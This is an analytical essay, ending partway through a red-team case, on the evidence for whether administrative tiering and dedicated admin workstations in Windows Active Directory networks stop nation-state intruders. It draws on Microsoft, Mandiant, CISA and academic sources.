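# Do administrative tiering and dedicated workstations stop nation-state operators? Weighing the evidence

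## What tiering and dedicated workstations are meant to stop

Under tiered administration, a computer network's most powerful administrator accounts never log in to ordinary computers. Tiering is paired with dedicated admin workstations, which are hardened computers used only for administration, with no email or general web browsing. Microsoft calls these privileged access workstations, or PAWs. Both measures are mainly for large organizations that run on Windows, and both are meant to stop one kind of attack, in which an intruder starts on an unimportant machine and ends up in control of everything.

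Government agencies recommend the two measures against both criminals and state operators, who are intruders that work for or with a government and have time, money and a chosen target. How much to rely on the measures against a state operator depends first on what the design does and what its limits are.

### Why administrator accounts matter

In a large organization, one central service usually controls who may log in to what. Microsoft's version, Active Directory, is the most widely used in the world, according to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Active Directory runs on servers called domain controllers, which hold an entry for every account and computer in the organization's "domain". A domain administrator can change any entry.

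A domain administrator's account has few limits. *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2*, a Microsoft white paper (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014), lists what it can do: create accounts, read or delete data, install or alter applications, and erase operating systems. A thief who holds the administrator's credentials can do the same. The six agencies add that control of Active Directory lets an intruder bypass other defenses to reach email, file servers and business applications, and that this control often extends to the organization's cloud services.

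### The attack in four steps

An intruder who wants a domain controller can start a long way from it.

An intruder first compromises one employee's computer, perhaps by getting the employee to open a malicious attachment. The intruder can then do whatever that employee can do, which may not be much.

Second, the intruder waits for an administrator to log in to that computer, or prompts a login by making the machine keep failing until someone calls support. Servers are better places to wait because administrators log in to them all the time. For that reason, SensePost's *From flat networks to locked up domains with tiering models* (2026), written by a penetration tester, lists administrative access to a Windows server as one of the most common routes to the highest privileges.

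Third, the intruder takes the credentials the administrator leaves on the computer. Windows keeps them in memory so that people don't have to retype a password for every shared folder, and whoever fully controls the computer may be able to extract them. The intruder can use a scrambled form of the password (the "hash" in the white paper's title) in place of the password itself, and if the administrator is still logged in, can act through the live session. A longer password or a smartcard therefore doesn't protect that session.

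Fourth, the intruder uses the stolen identity to log in to a domain controller.

The middle steps often repeat. An intruder steals a support technician's account from an employee's computer, uses it to log in to more computers, and finds a more privileged account on one of them. Jungles and colleagues describe the intruder's view of a network as a graph of dependencies between computers and accounts, to which each stolen credential adds connections. After the first step, the intruder may not need another software flaw, because each login uses a valid credential. Valid logins are also hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

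### The tiers and how they are enforced

Tiering cuts the graph into levels. Jungles and colleagues define three, and they give each account, server, workstation and application exactly one.

| Tier | What its administrators control | Where their accounts may log in |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Active Directory, the domain controllers and anything that can take control of them | Tier 0 systems only |
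| Tier 1 | Business servers and the applications on them | Servers, never employees' computers |
| Tier 2 | Employees' computers and other user devices | Employees' computers |

Tiering imposes two prohibitions. An account may not log in to a machine in a lower tier, because the login could leave its credentials there. An account in a lower tier also may not control anything in a higher one, whether directly or through software that runs on both. The white paper adapts these rules from two older models of computer security: Bell–LaPadula, which stops secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, and Biba, which stops untrusted input from flowing up. The model still permits a lower tier to use services that a higher one provides, such as the password checks that an employee's computer needs from a domain controller.

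People whose jobs span several tiers need several accounts, each with its own password. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, Microsoft field engineer Loder (2017) counts up to four per person: one for email and daily work and one for each tier. He concedes that this "gets hard to do" and accepts a minimum of three, as long as the Tier 0 account stays separate.

An organization can enforce tiering in two ways. The simpler way is to push out settings that make its servers and workstations refuse logins by higher-tier accounts, whether at the keyboard, over the network or through a remote desktop. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* lists these settings first. They are the weaker option because the lower-tier machine enforces them, and an intruder may already control that machine. In the stronger option, the domain controller checks which computer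 a Tier 0 account is logging in from and rejects the request if that computer is not on the approved list. SensePost argues for this kind of technical enforcement because a tired administrator at eleven at night will take a shortcut, and one shortcut can break the model.

Microsoft published the tiers in this form in 2014. Its *Enterprise access model* has since replaced them with a scheme that also covers cloud services and expands Tier 0 into a "control plane". The intent is the same, and people still use the old terms.

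### A system is only as trustworthy as what controls it

The boundary of Tier 0 is harder to draw than it looks in the table. The test is Microsoft's clean source principle. *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* states it as a requirement that "all security dependencies" be as trustworthy as the object they secure. A dependency here is anything that can control the object, so an intruder who can control a domain controller's dependency can also control the domain controller.

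Control passes along chains, so the rule does too. Give every system a level of trust by itself, T. The trust that system x really deserves is then

E(x) = the lowest T among x and everything that controls x, directly or through other systems.

One weak system anywhere upstream sets the value for everything below it, and extra hardening of x does not raise it.

Applied consistently, the rule greatly expands Tier 0. Loder explains that if the domain controllers are virtual machines, the people who run the virtualization platform and its storage are Tier 0 administrators. If a central console controls the antivirus agent on a domain controller, that console is also Tier 0, as is any other management software that can control the machine. He warns that some organizations may find that everything they own is Tier 0, which would leave them with no tiers at all. UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model*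 places the university's software-distribution server, backup manager and remote-access gateway in Tier 0 alongside the domain administrators.

The principle is simple but hard to follow. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) says that modern organizations violate it constantly. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft says much the same of its customers. Most of those customers' networks grew over decades and contain many thousands of control relationships, some of them circular.

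### Workstations, jump servers and temporary rights

The rule also requires dedicated workstations, because an administrator's computer controls whatever the administrator controls. A computer that manages domain controllers must therefore be as clean as they are. Loder tells administrators to treat it as a portable domain controller. Jungles and colleagues recommend building it from verified installation media, allowing only approved administrative software to run, restricting USB devices and blocking outbound Internet access. Where administrators manage cloud services through a browser, Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* limits the browser to a short list of known administrative sites. These restrictions are meant to keep email and web browsing, the usual ways in for attackers, off the workstation.

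One laptop can be used for both administration and everyday work only if the clean administrative system is the host and the everyday desktop runs as a virtual machine inside it. In the reverse arrangement, the system used for email controls the administrative one.

A jump server is an intermediate machine through which administrators must pass to reach sensitive systems. It gives the organization a single place to enforce restrictions, but it does not secure the computer an administrator connects from. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats administration from a less trusted device as a design error, and says that the device can be one of the easiest paths into the target, even through a jump server. SensePost's tester reports using this path against clients several times. He took over an ordinary computer from which an administrator had logged in to the jump server, then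 used the open session, which had already passed multi-factor login. A jump server also concentrates risk, because a flaw in its own software may give an attacker access to every tier behind it.

With time-limited elevation, an account holds no administrative rights until its owner requests them, often with a colleague's approval, and it loses them after a set period. This shortens the time in which a stolen credential is useful. Loder (2017) describes the safest administrators as "those with admin access to nothing". Some vendors say that their elevation products make up for a less secure device. Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience of investigating incidents. Its position is logical because an intruder who controls the computer can wait until the administrator elevates and then act within the approved session.

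### An invented company

Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 computers and six domain administrators, who use their powerful accounts for everything, including laptop repairs. Each administrator logs in to five different computers a day, for a total of 30, so any given computer has a 1.5 percent chance of a visit each day. If the visits are random, an intruder who controls one computer for 30 working days has a 36 percent chance that a domain administrator will log in to it (1 − 0.985³⁰). With ten computers, the chance is about 99 percent. The intruder only has to wait, and the wait is shorter if one of those computers breaks down and an administrator logs in to repair it.

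Now the company adopts the whole design. Its Tier 0 consists of three domain controllers, three supporting servers (certificates, backup and the link to its cloud accounts) and six new dedicated workstations. Tier 0 credentials may appear only on those twelve machines.

The first step of the attack is as easy as before. Employees still read email, and one of them will open the wrong attachment.

The second step mostly fails. Support calls are now handled by someone with a Tier 2 account. The intruder can steal that account and use it to spread across employees' computers, which is still a serious incident, but the domain administrator's credential is no longer on those computers. The daily rate falls from 1.5 percent to the rate at which six people break the rules.

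Dedicated workstations remove a shortcut in the third step. Previously, the six administrators read their own email on the computers they used to run the domain, so an intruder who reached one of those machines didn't need to wait. Temporary rights make anything stolen less useful. If an administrator elevates twice a week for two hours each time, the account has elevated rights for 4 of the week's 168 hours, or about 2 percent.

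At the fourth step, the domain controller refuses any Tier 0 login from outside the twelve machines. If an administrator carelessly types the Tier 0 password on an ordinary laptop, the intruder may capture it but cannot simply replay it from that laptop.

The intruder's remaining option is to get onto one of the twelve machines, or onto a system that controls them. The company may have overlooked some of those systems. If two engineers outside the group of six run the platform that hosts the domain controllers, the company in effect has eight domain administrators, and two of them read email on the computers they use to manage that platform.

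### What the design does not promise

No part of the design prevents the first compromise. The white paper starts from "assume breach" and acknowledges that even a very restricted environment may contain a weak link that a determined adversary could find. CISA's *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation*, the US cybersecurity agency's advice on setting up dedicated workstations quickly during an incident, also warns that they will not protect a network from an adversary who already has privileged access.

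The design also does not protect data that ordinary users can read. If 300 of the manufacturer's engineers can open its product designs, an intruder on any one of their computers can copy them without needing access to a domain controller. There is a related gap in Tier 1, which holds the business data. Loder points out that an organization can secure Tier 0 well and still leave one vulnerable service account with standing rights over every server, and he doubts that such an organization has gained much.

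Flaws in the Tier 0 systems themselves are a third opening. Every computer in the domain has to reach a domain controller to log in. A company can block the lower tiers from the controllers' administrative services, but it must leave the login services open, and a new flaw in one of those could let an intruder bypass the tiers. Microsoft treats attacks on applications, operating systems and hardware as outside the scope of access control and leaves them to other defenses, such as prompt updates.

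The remaining claims are moderate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that tiering makes many known techniques against Active Directory much harder and a few impossible, which pushes intruders toward riskier methods that defenders are more likely to notice. This is the agencies' expert judgment, and they give no measurements to support it. cirosec's *Microsoft Tiering Model*, a guide by a German security consultancy, describes two outcomes for an intruder who already has an ordinary account. In the better one, the intruder gives up and looks for an easier victim. In the other, a motivated and competent intruder keeps going, and the measures give the defenders time, which helps only if they can detect the intrusion and act on it. A state operator with a chosen target has little reason to switch to an easier one.

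## Deciding whether an intrusion tests the controls at all

When a state operator breaks into a company that has dedicated admin workstations, the workstations haven't necessarily failed, because the intruder may never have encountered them. A year without incidents is even weaker evidence in their favor, because nobody can observe that a network is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, concludes from this that one successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is enough to keep intruders out, but no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary. An intrusion could therefore refute the claim that tiering stops state operators, but only if it tested the tiering.

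### Four questions to ask of a report

1. Who was the intruder? It could be a state operator, a criminal who could have moved on to an easier victim, or a hired tester. Victims have some reason to blame a state, since losing to one is less embarrassing.
2. Were the controls in force on the route the intruder took? Coverage was full if technical enforcement applied to every relevant account and machine on that route, and partial if it applied to only some of them. It was on paper only if the organization had a policy that nothing enforced or that staff routinely ignored.
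3. Did the intruder meet the controls, by attempting something they exist to refuse?
4. What happened next?

The coverage grade applies to a single route, because a company can have full coverage on one route to its domain controllers and none on another.

The third question rules out many cases. If an intruder copies product designs from an engineer's laptop, the theft doesn't test the tiers, so it is no evidence about whether tiering holds under attack. It is good evidence against the belief that tiering protects the designs, and a careful reader weighs the two claims separately. Attackers also adapt, as Herley notes about security measures in general, and may leave one path alone because another is easier. If an intruder avoids the administrators' workstations because they look difficult, the controls have changed the intruder's plan without being tested, but investigators can rarely tell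 when this has happened.

Investigators often can't establish the intruder's route. *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, gives each entry method's share only among investigations that identified one. Kutscher's (2026) summary of the findings, also titled *M-Trends 2026*, adds that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while standard practice is to keep logs for 90. By the time anyone looks, the record of how they got in is gone. A case with no known route has no coverage grade, and it is better to set it aside than to guess.

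### What "stopped" can mean

The answer to the fourth question is one or more of four outcomes. Each has a rough counterpart in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, engineering guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

| Outcome | What happened to the intruder | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Tried, and achieved nothing | Negate |
| Confined to a lower level | Took over systems in one tier but none in a higher one | Contain |
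| Delayed | Reached the goal, but later or at greater cost than planned | Delay, exert |
| Exposed to defenders | Did something that defenders noticed | Detect |

NIST warns against assuming that any of these effects is complete, even those with names like "negate". It has modest expectations for the two techniques that tiering combines. Restricting privileges should impede adversaries by making credentials take more time and effort to obtain, and separating systems by importance and trustworthiness should contain them. NIST also says that its analysis cannot show how strong any effect would be against an advanced adversary. That can be measured only for a particular system, with stated assumptions about how people run it and who attacks it.

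Without these distinctions, "stopped" can mislead. Suppose a security director tells the board that tiering stopped an intrusion. The intruder had controlled the business servers for two months and copied the customer database, but never reached a domain controller. The board would think tiering had prevented the intrusion, when it had only confined the intruder. The value of confinement depends on where the organization keeps what it most needs to protect.

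Delay helps only defenders who detect the intrusion, as cirosec notes. Kutscher reports that in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days. Two more weeks of work would matter little to such an intruder if nobody is looking. The extra effort can still hurt the adversary because, as NIST points out, it may have to use methods it was saving for more valuable targets. Exposure, similarly, matters only if someone responds.

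One intrusion can have several outcomes. In an invented example, a manufacturer's domain controllers accept Tier 0 logins from only twelve machines, but its two virtualization engineers are outside Tier 0. A state operator captures a domain administrator's password on an ordinary laptop and tries it there, and the domain controller refuses the login. Five weeks later, the operator finds the two engineers, takes over one of their computers and gains control of the domain through the virtualization platform they run. Coverage was full on the password route, where the control held, but only partial on the engineers' route. The overall outcome was a five-week delay. If someone had investigated the refused login in the first week, the outcome could have been exposure, and perhaps prevention.

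### Biases in the published cases

Woods and Seymour (2023) note in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* that no authority collects evidence on security controls and ranks them by how well they work, so readers have to rely on what victims, investigators and testers choose to publish.

Investigators mostly see victims. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of its own incident investigations in 2025, and a company whose workstations stopped an intrusion had no reason to hire an investigator. Counting the breached organizations that had the controls will therefore underrate the controls. The same sample can also make them look more effective than they are. Finding that 90 percent of victims had no tiering is no evidence of a benefit if 90 percent of comparable organizations have no tiering either. Microsoft's figures on ransomware victims need the same comparison.

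Failed attacks rarely become public. An intruder who gives up after a refused login may leave a single line in a log, and a company that notices gains little by announcing it. These missing cases would mostly favor the controls, so their absence biases the published evidence against the controls. Vendors like to publish their own products' successes, which biases the evidence in the controls' favor.

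Victims' public accounts of a breach are likely to favor the victim, because lawyers often limit what investigators record and disclose. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers who direct the response to a breach often advise investigators not to write down remediation steps or produce formal reports, and restrict access to any documents that do exist. Its evidence included 69 expert interviews, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response*. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) explains that lawyers can limit and shape this documentation to keep damaging information from plaintiffs, regulators and the media. This can bias the evidence about tiering in either direction. A company that had tiering only on paper may claim that it had tiering, and readers then blame the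 design for a breach it had no chance to prevent. The company may also claim that its defenses limited the damage, which gives the design credit it may not deserve.

Red teams work under limits that state operators ignore. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on financial institutions, sets a minimum of 12 weeks (84 days) for active testing. The median espionage intruder in Mandiant's cases had 122 days. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may also prepare for months, without the moral, ethical and legal limits that bind testers. These differences make controls look stronger than they would be against a state. Controls can also look weaker than they are if the testers received "leg-ups", which are access or information that the organization may provide when testers run out of time or the defenses hold, so that the exercise can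 continue. A reader who learns only that the testers reached their target will then underrate the control that held. Guidance on test reports in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) requires a list of leg-ups and of the objectives that the testers did and did not reach. Readers need to check CISA's red-team reports for the same information.

For state operators, the most important bias comes from undetected intrusions. In 2025, 52 percent of the organizations in Mandiant's investigations discovered the intrusion themselves, 34 percent heard of it from outsiders, and 14 percent learned of it from the attacker, usually in a ransom note. Spies do not send ransom notes, so their victims must find the intrusion themselves or hear of it from an outsider. A state intrusion that stays hidden looks the same as no intrusion, so this bias makes the controls look more effective than they are, and it is probably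 largest for the most capable intruders. No one can calculate a correction, because the number of missing cases is unknown.

### The reply that "the control was not properly implemented"

When an intruder gets through, supporters of a control often reply that the organization had not implemented it properly. They are often right, and the coverage grades exist to identify such cases. The reply is fair if the supporters wrote down what proper implementation required before the intrusion, the gap lay on the intruder's route, and they can name the step that the missing part would have blocked. If they don't count a breach at a loosely tiered company against tiering, they also shouldn't count an uneventful year there in its favor.

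The clean source principle makes this reply easy to abuse, because it puts everything that can control a domain controller in Tier 0. An intruder who took over a domain controller must have done so through something, so a supporter can always say afterwards that the organization drew the Tier 0 boundary in the wrong place. If no intrusion can count as a failure of tiering, nobody can use the claim that tiering works to predict what will happen to organizations that adopt it. Herley finds the same fault in the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so elastic that nobody can convincingly show that a case meets it.

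His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For tiering, the claim might be that state operators who take over an employee's computer will less often reach a domain controller within 90 days if the organization accepts Tier 0 logins only from listed machines and has listed every system on a published inventory of dependencies. A fair comparison that found no difference would count against the claim.

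Such a comparison is hard to make for state intrusions. Herley gives three reasons why a useful measure may show no effect. It may be a second line of defense that was never needed, like lifeboats on a ship that doesn't sink. Attackers may have switched to another path. Or the attack may be so rare that only an enormous sample would show a difference. All three apply here, so judging these controls depends heavily on reading individual cases well.

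Supporters may still learn from a failure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), which draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. After a breach through the virtualization platform, supporters can reasonably add that platform to the definition of Tier 0, as long as they then test the amended claim against the next case.

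Someone deciding whether to adopt tiering also needs to know how often organizations fully enforce it. Suppose that full enforcement defeats 90 percent of attempts on a route, that one adopter in three achieves it, and that the others gain nothing. An organization with no reason to expect better than average should plan on tiering defeating 30 percent of those attempts, and should count failures caused by poor implementation when it judges the control.

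### Four routes into an invented company

Even a control that works perfectly can seem to achieve little against a state operator. Suppose an intruder has four independent routes to a company's domain controllers, each with a 30 percent chance of success. One route is to steal an administrator's credential from an ordinary computer. A state operator tries all four routes and has a 76 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7⁴). A criminal tries only the credential route and moves on if it fails.

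The company closes the credential route first and then the others, one at a time.

| Routes still open | State operator's chance | Criminal's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Closing the first route leaves the criminal with no chance of success and lowers the state operator's chance by ten percentage points. The control worked equally well in both groups, but someone who studied only criminal attacks would call it a complete success, while someone who studied only state intrusions might call it useless because most still succeeded. Each further closure lowers the state operator's chance by more than the one before, and closing the last route would remove the final 30 points.

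Real routes are seldom independent, and the effect of closing one depends on how they are connected. If two of the other routes also require a Tier 0 login from an unapproved machine, a single control closes three routes and leaves the operator with a 30 percent chance. A shared cause can have the opposite effect. If all four routes work when the defenders are careless and all four fail when they are not, the operator's chance is 30 percent from the start, and closing up to three routes doesn't change it. The operator may also spend the time saved on a closed route on the other three. If that raises the chance on each to 35 percent, the total falls only from 76 to 73 percent.

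Detection also connects the routes, because a failed attempt on one can end the whole intrusion. Suppose each failure carries a 20 percent chance that defenders notice and remove the intruder. With four open routes, the operator now succeeds 61 percent of the time. If the company closes one route, the operator succeeds 56 percent of the time when they know to skip it and 45 percent when they try it first. In this example, closing the route reduces the operator's chance of success about three times as much when they try it first as when they skip it.

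## Reading the incident statistics on criminal attacks

The published figures most relevant to dedicated workstations come from ransomware cases. In the cases that matter here, a person breaks into a company, moves through the network to reach a powerful account, uses it to encrypt as many computers as possible, and then demands payment. Tiering is meant to block that route, but the intruder is usually a criminal rather than a state operator.

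### Microsoft's ransomware cases of 2021 and 2022

The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2022) summarizes the ransomware cases that Microsoft's response and recovery teams handled between July 2021 and June 2022. The most common weakness, found in 93 percent of cases, was insufficient control over privileged access and movement between computers. Administrators at 84 percent of the victims did not use controls such as time-limited elevation. None of the victims had properly separated their administrative credentials by managing critical systems from dedicated workstations.

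These figures are out of date. Microsoft (2025) found that more than 40 percent of ransomware attacks involved both cloud and on-premises systems, up from less than 5 percent two years earlier. A company that separates its administrators only within Active Directory would leave part of such an attack's route unprotected.

### How much "none" proves

Microsoft does not say how many victims the summary covers, but the number may be 25, judging by the percentages. The "none" appears alongside ten percentages for specific weaknesses, and all ten are multiples of four. So are the shares of the eight industries the victims came from. This pattern fits 25 cases, since each would count for 4 percent. With 50 cases, about half of the percentages should be even numbers not divisible by four. Still, 25 is only an inference, and the 93 percent does not fit it, though that figure may come from a different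 or larger set.

Suppose a share p of comparable companies have the controls, and the controls do not affect which companies fall victim. The probability that none of n victims has the controls is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for 25 victims and for an assumed 50.

| Comparable companies with the controls | Chance of "none" among 25 victims | Chance of "none" among 50 victims |
|---|---|---|
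| 1% | 78% | 61% |
| 5% | 28% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

If one comparable company in twenty had the controls, finding none among 25 victims would be unremarkable, and chance would still produce that result about one time in thirteen among 50. If one in five had them, chance would be a very poor explanation. How much the finding means therefore depends on how common the controls were among similar companies that escaped, and Microsoft doesn't give that figure. Adoption may well have been low, since some administrators must use four accounts under the full design.

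Ruling out luck does not establish how well the controls work. Suppose again that one in five comparable companies has them, and that they halve the risk of a successful ransomware attack. About 11 percent of victims would then have the controls, and a sample of 25 victims would still include no company with them about 5 percent of the time. It would take far more cases to show that criminals almost never beat dedicated workstations.

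Microsoft's standard for "proper" separation covered the management of both identity systems and other high-value assets, including business-critical applications. A company that managed its domain controllers from dedicated workstations but its business applications from ordinary laptops would presumably have failed, and counted the same as a company with no separation at all. The responders also made this judgment after a criminal had taken over the domain, when they had little reason to describe its administration as properly separated.

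### Victims that lacked almost everything

The same victims had many other gaps.

| Control that was missing or ineffective | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention | 92% |
| Multi-factor login for powerful accounts | 88% |
| Time-limited elevation and similar controls | 84% |
| Response plan | 76% |
| Process for installing security updates | 68% |
| Software that detects intruders on individual computers | 60% |

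Although 93 percent of victims had weak privilege controls, that figure does not prove that the weak controls let the attackers succeed. Almost as many victims lacked data-loss prevention, which tries to stop sensitive files from leaving the company but does nothing to keep an intruder away from a domain controller. Both percentages probably reflect, in part, what most companies lacked in 2022.

The gaps also tend to occur together. A company that can keep dedicated workstations running probably installs updates and monitors its computers too. If such companies rarely fall to ransomware, the workstations are part of the reason, but nobody can tell how large a part without comparing companies that are alike in most other respects.

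At 16 percent of the victims, administrators used time-limited elevation or something like it, and 12 percent of the victims had multi-factor login for their powerful accounts. With 25 victims, that would be four and three organizations, respectively. Microsoft does not describe how the intruders got in and moved around, so these cases get no coverage grade. They fit the company's position that elevation cannot make up for an administrator's insecure computer.

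### A better comparison

Microsoft's model of how ransomware crews choose their victims suggests what a better study would look like. The company built the model from security data for the first half of 2022:

| Stage | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Potential targets | 2,500 |
| Encounter activity linked to known ransomware attackers | 60 |
| Attackers get in | 20 |
| Ransomware attack succeeds | 1 |

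Tiering is designed to limit an intruder who has already got in, so it can do little about the first two drops. Any benefit should appear in the last drop, from twenty organizations to one. The relevant comparison is therefore between ransomware victims and the other nineteen, where similar criminals got in but did not complete the attack. If dedicated workstations work, they should be more common among the nineteen than among the victims.

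Such a study could be small. Suppose researchers compare 25 victims with 100 of these near misses, and find the controls at 15 of the near misses and none of the victims. If the controls made no difference, all 15 would fall among the near misses by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The researchers would have to grade each company's controls without knowing what happened to it. They would also have to match the groups by size and revenue because, in the model, the criminals who carry out the attacks favor targets with more impact or profit. Some near misses may have escaped only because the intruders had a richer victim to work on.

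Following companies forward in time is much harder because successful attacks are rare, and Herley's warning about rare attacks applies even to ransomware. At a rate of one in 2,500, we would expect four victims among 10,000 companies without the controls. If the controls were perfect, there would be none among another 10,000 companies that had them. But even if the controls did nothing, four victims would all fall in the first group by chance one time in sixteen. If the controls halved the risk, we would expect about four victims in the first group and two in the second, and researchers could learn almost nothing from that difference.

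Insurers are well placed to make such comparisons. They can ask about controls when a company applies for cover, before anyone knows who will make a claim, and they know about the customers who never claim. But a company may answer yes for a control it has written into policy but not implemented, and a yes to a question about "privileged access management" could mean either a password vault or a fully separated Tier 0. Companies that answered yes may also have other controls that explain a lower claim rate, unless the insurer adjusted for them.

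Engineers can also measure the effect of separation without waiting for an attack, by counting the computers that give an intruder a way to control the domain before and after the change. In the invented manufacturer with 2,000 computers, six domain administrators would log on to about 730 different computers in 30 working days, leaving credentials that an intruder could steal on each. After the change, only two ordinary computers provide a path to the domain controllers. They belong to the virtualization engineers, whom the company forgot to include in Tier 0.

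For a criminal who lands on a computer at random, the chance that it leads to the domain falls from 36 percent to 0.1 percent, a reduction of 99.7 percent. A state operator who has spent a month learning who runs the company's systems will look for the two engineers whose computers still lead there. Counting routes is therefore a good measure of protection against intruders who take whatever computer they get, but a poor one against those who search for the remaining routes.

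### Later figures that separate criminals from spies

Recent industry reports still recommend tiering and dedicated workstations, but without statistics on how well they work. In the takeaways from its latest annual report, Microsoft (2026) names tiered administration among the best safeguards against cyberattacks but gives no figure to support that judgment. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) advises companies to use hardened privileged access workstations and to treat virtualization platforms as Tier 0. This advice is based on cases in which ransomware crews targeted identity services, virtualization platforms and backups so that victims could not recover without paying. Those cases are a good reason to protect Tier 0, but Mandiant's advice does not include a count of the victims that already had such workstations.

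Recent figures say more about who the attackers were. Microsoft's 2025 report breaks down the motives in its incident-response cases, where its investigators could identify one:

| Motive | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Data theft | 37% |
| Extortion | 33% |
| Destruction or ransomware | 19% |
| Building infrastructure for other attacks | 7% |
| Espionage alone | 4% |

Microsoft's announcement, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), adds the second and third rows to get 52 percent. Its headline refers to cyberattacks in general, but the data cover only cases that Microsoft's own teams investigated. The 4 percent may also be too low, because a state's theft of product designs could be counted as data theft, and because a spy's motive may be harder to identify than that of someone who sends a ransom note.

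Mandiant counts clusters of related attacker activity, whereas Microsoft counts cases. Of the clusters Mandiant observed in 2025, 41 percent had a financial motive, down from 55 percent the year before, and 16 percent were engaged in espionage, up from 8 percent. One cluster may have attacked a single company or fifty, so these figures cannot be compared with Microsoft's.

Both datasets separate criminals from spies, but neither breakdown shows which victims had dedicated workstations. A figure for all attacks mostly describes criminals. Suppose 4 percent of a firm's cases are espionage, and tiering would have stopped 90 percent of the other attacks but none of the espionage. The firm could truthfully report that tiering would have stopped 86 percent of all attacks, but that number would badly mislead a defense ministry trying to stop espionage.

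The 2022 figure of "none" is narrower still because it covers only ransomware cases. A few of those could have involved a state, since Microsoft reported the same year that Iranian state operators were using ransomware. But the summary does not identify the attackers, and it cannot show how the controls perform against a state operator who wants to stay hidden.

### Why the results do not carry over to state operators

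It is reasonable to use these controls against ransomware, though the case rests more on how the attack works than on the 2022 percentages. According to Microsoft, criminals who want to encrypt an entire organization depend on a highly privileged account, such as a domain administrator's. Its experts studied more than 100 ransomware incidents in depth, apparently a separate set from the one behind the 2022 percentages. In 75 percent of them, the attackers used a compromised account with elevated rights to spread their software. Almost any crew that wants to encrypt everything needs to go through Tier 0. The victims' records are consistent with the controls blocking that path, but they do not show how often the controls do so.

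According to Microsoft, criminals are opportunists who look for large volumes of data to sell or use for extortion, while state operators look for specific information, such as intellectual property or state secrets. An ordinary account may be enough to read that information, as with the manufacturer's product designs.

Criminals also respond to difficulty and risk. Microsoft argues that ransomware attackers want "easy profits" and that hardening disrupts their business by making attacks more expensive. Its caseload offers some indirect support. In the year to June 2022, its teams received fewer ransomware reports from North America and Europe and more from Latin America. Microsoft wrote that criminals may have moved to softer targets where police were less likely to pursue them. It had seen no broad improvement in security that could explain the fall, and thought law enforcement and geopolitical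 events were the most likely causes. If so, criminals were reacting at least partly to the risk of arrest. It is plausible that they react as strongly to tiering, but that is a further assumption.

Tiering can deter criminals by making an attack take more work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a crew needs 20 hours for a 30 percent chance of success against an ordinary company, and 60 hours for a 15 percent chance against one with tiering. That is 1.5 percentage points of success per hour at the first company and 0.25 at the second. If both would pay the same ransom, the crew can expect six times as much per hour from the first, so the second is safer mainly because the crew has an easier target.

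AI may weaken this protection. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, a summary by a Microsoft employee (Microsoft, 2026), reports that the company's own attack testers think AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to find and exploit existing paths, without creating a new class of attack. If AI cut the work by nine-tenths at both companies, an hour spent on the tiered company would yield 2.5 points, more than an hour at the ordinary company used to. The crew would still prefer the ordinary company, but it might have time to attack both. This has not yet happened on a large scale. Security researchers documented the first automated ransomware extortion attack in July 2026, but Microsoft still sees few AI-orchestrated attacks, and people direct most complex intrusions.

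A state operator ordered to get one company's designs does not choose between the two companies. The extra 40 hours may be a small burden for a government, and the operator can try again after a failed attempt. If each attempt on the tiered company has a 15 percent chance of success and the defenders notice none of the failures, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one of four attempts will succeed. State operators often have time for four attempts, since espionage in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds.

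## Reading red-team reports where administrator roles were partly separated

Government red-team reports describe attacks that are closer to a state intrusion than those in the ransomware statistics. CISA teams break into American organizations' networks while imitating capable attackers, and the agency publishes some of the results in coordination with those organizations. Because the testers know every step they took, a reader can judge how well the controls covered each attack route, which is often impossible after a real intrusion.

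In three of these assessments, the organization had separated some of its administrators' accounts, jump servers or workstations from the rest. The red team still took control of the Windows domain each time. The implications for tiering depend on which barriers were on the team's route.

### A jump server that two groups of administrators shared

The longest assessment lasted about eight months in 2023, at a large civilian agency of the US government. CISA (2024) published the findings in July 2024. For the first five months, the red team imitated attackers, starting with a state operator. The agency's defenders had no notice and did not detect the team. The team spent the remaining three months working with them.

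The agency had separated some administrators by role. Those who managed employees' workstations used different jump servers from those who managed servers. However, server and domain administrators occasionally used the same one, so Tier 0 accounts sometimes logged in to a machine that a Tier 1 account could control.

The team used phishing to get into one employee's workstation. On an open file share, it found passwords that a former employee had left behind for service accounts, which are used by software rather than people. CISA reports that one of these accounts had administrator rights over most servers in the domain. With the accounts, the team took over two servers running management software, which can install programs and change settings on many computers at once. It stole a credential from server administrators logged in there and used it to take over a jump server. It then waited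 for a domain administrator to log in and used that person's session to reach a domain controller, where it could copy the credentials of every account in the domain.

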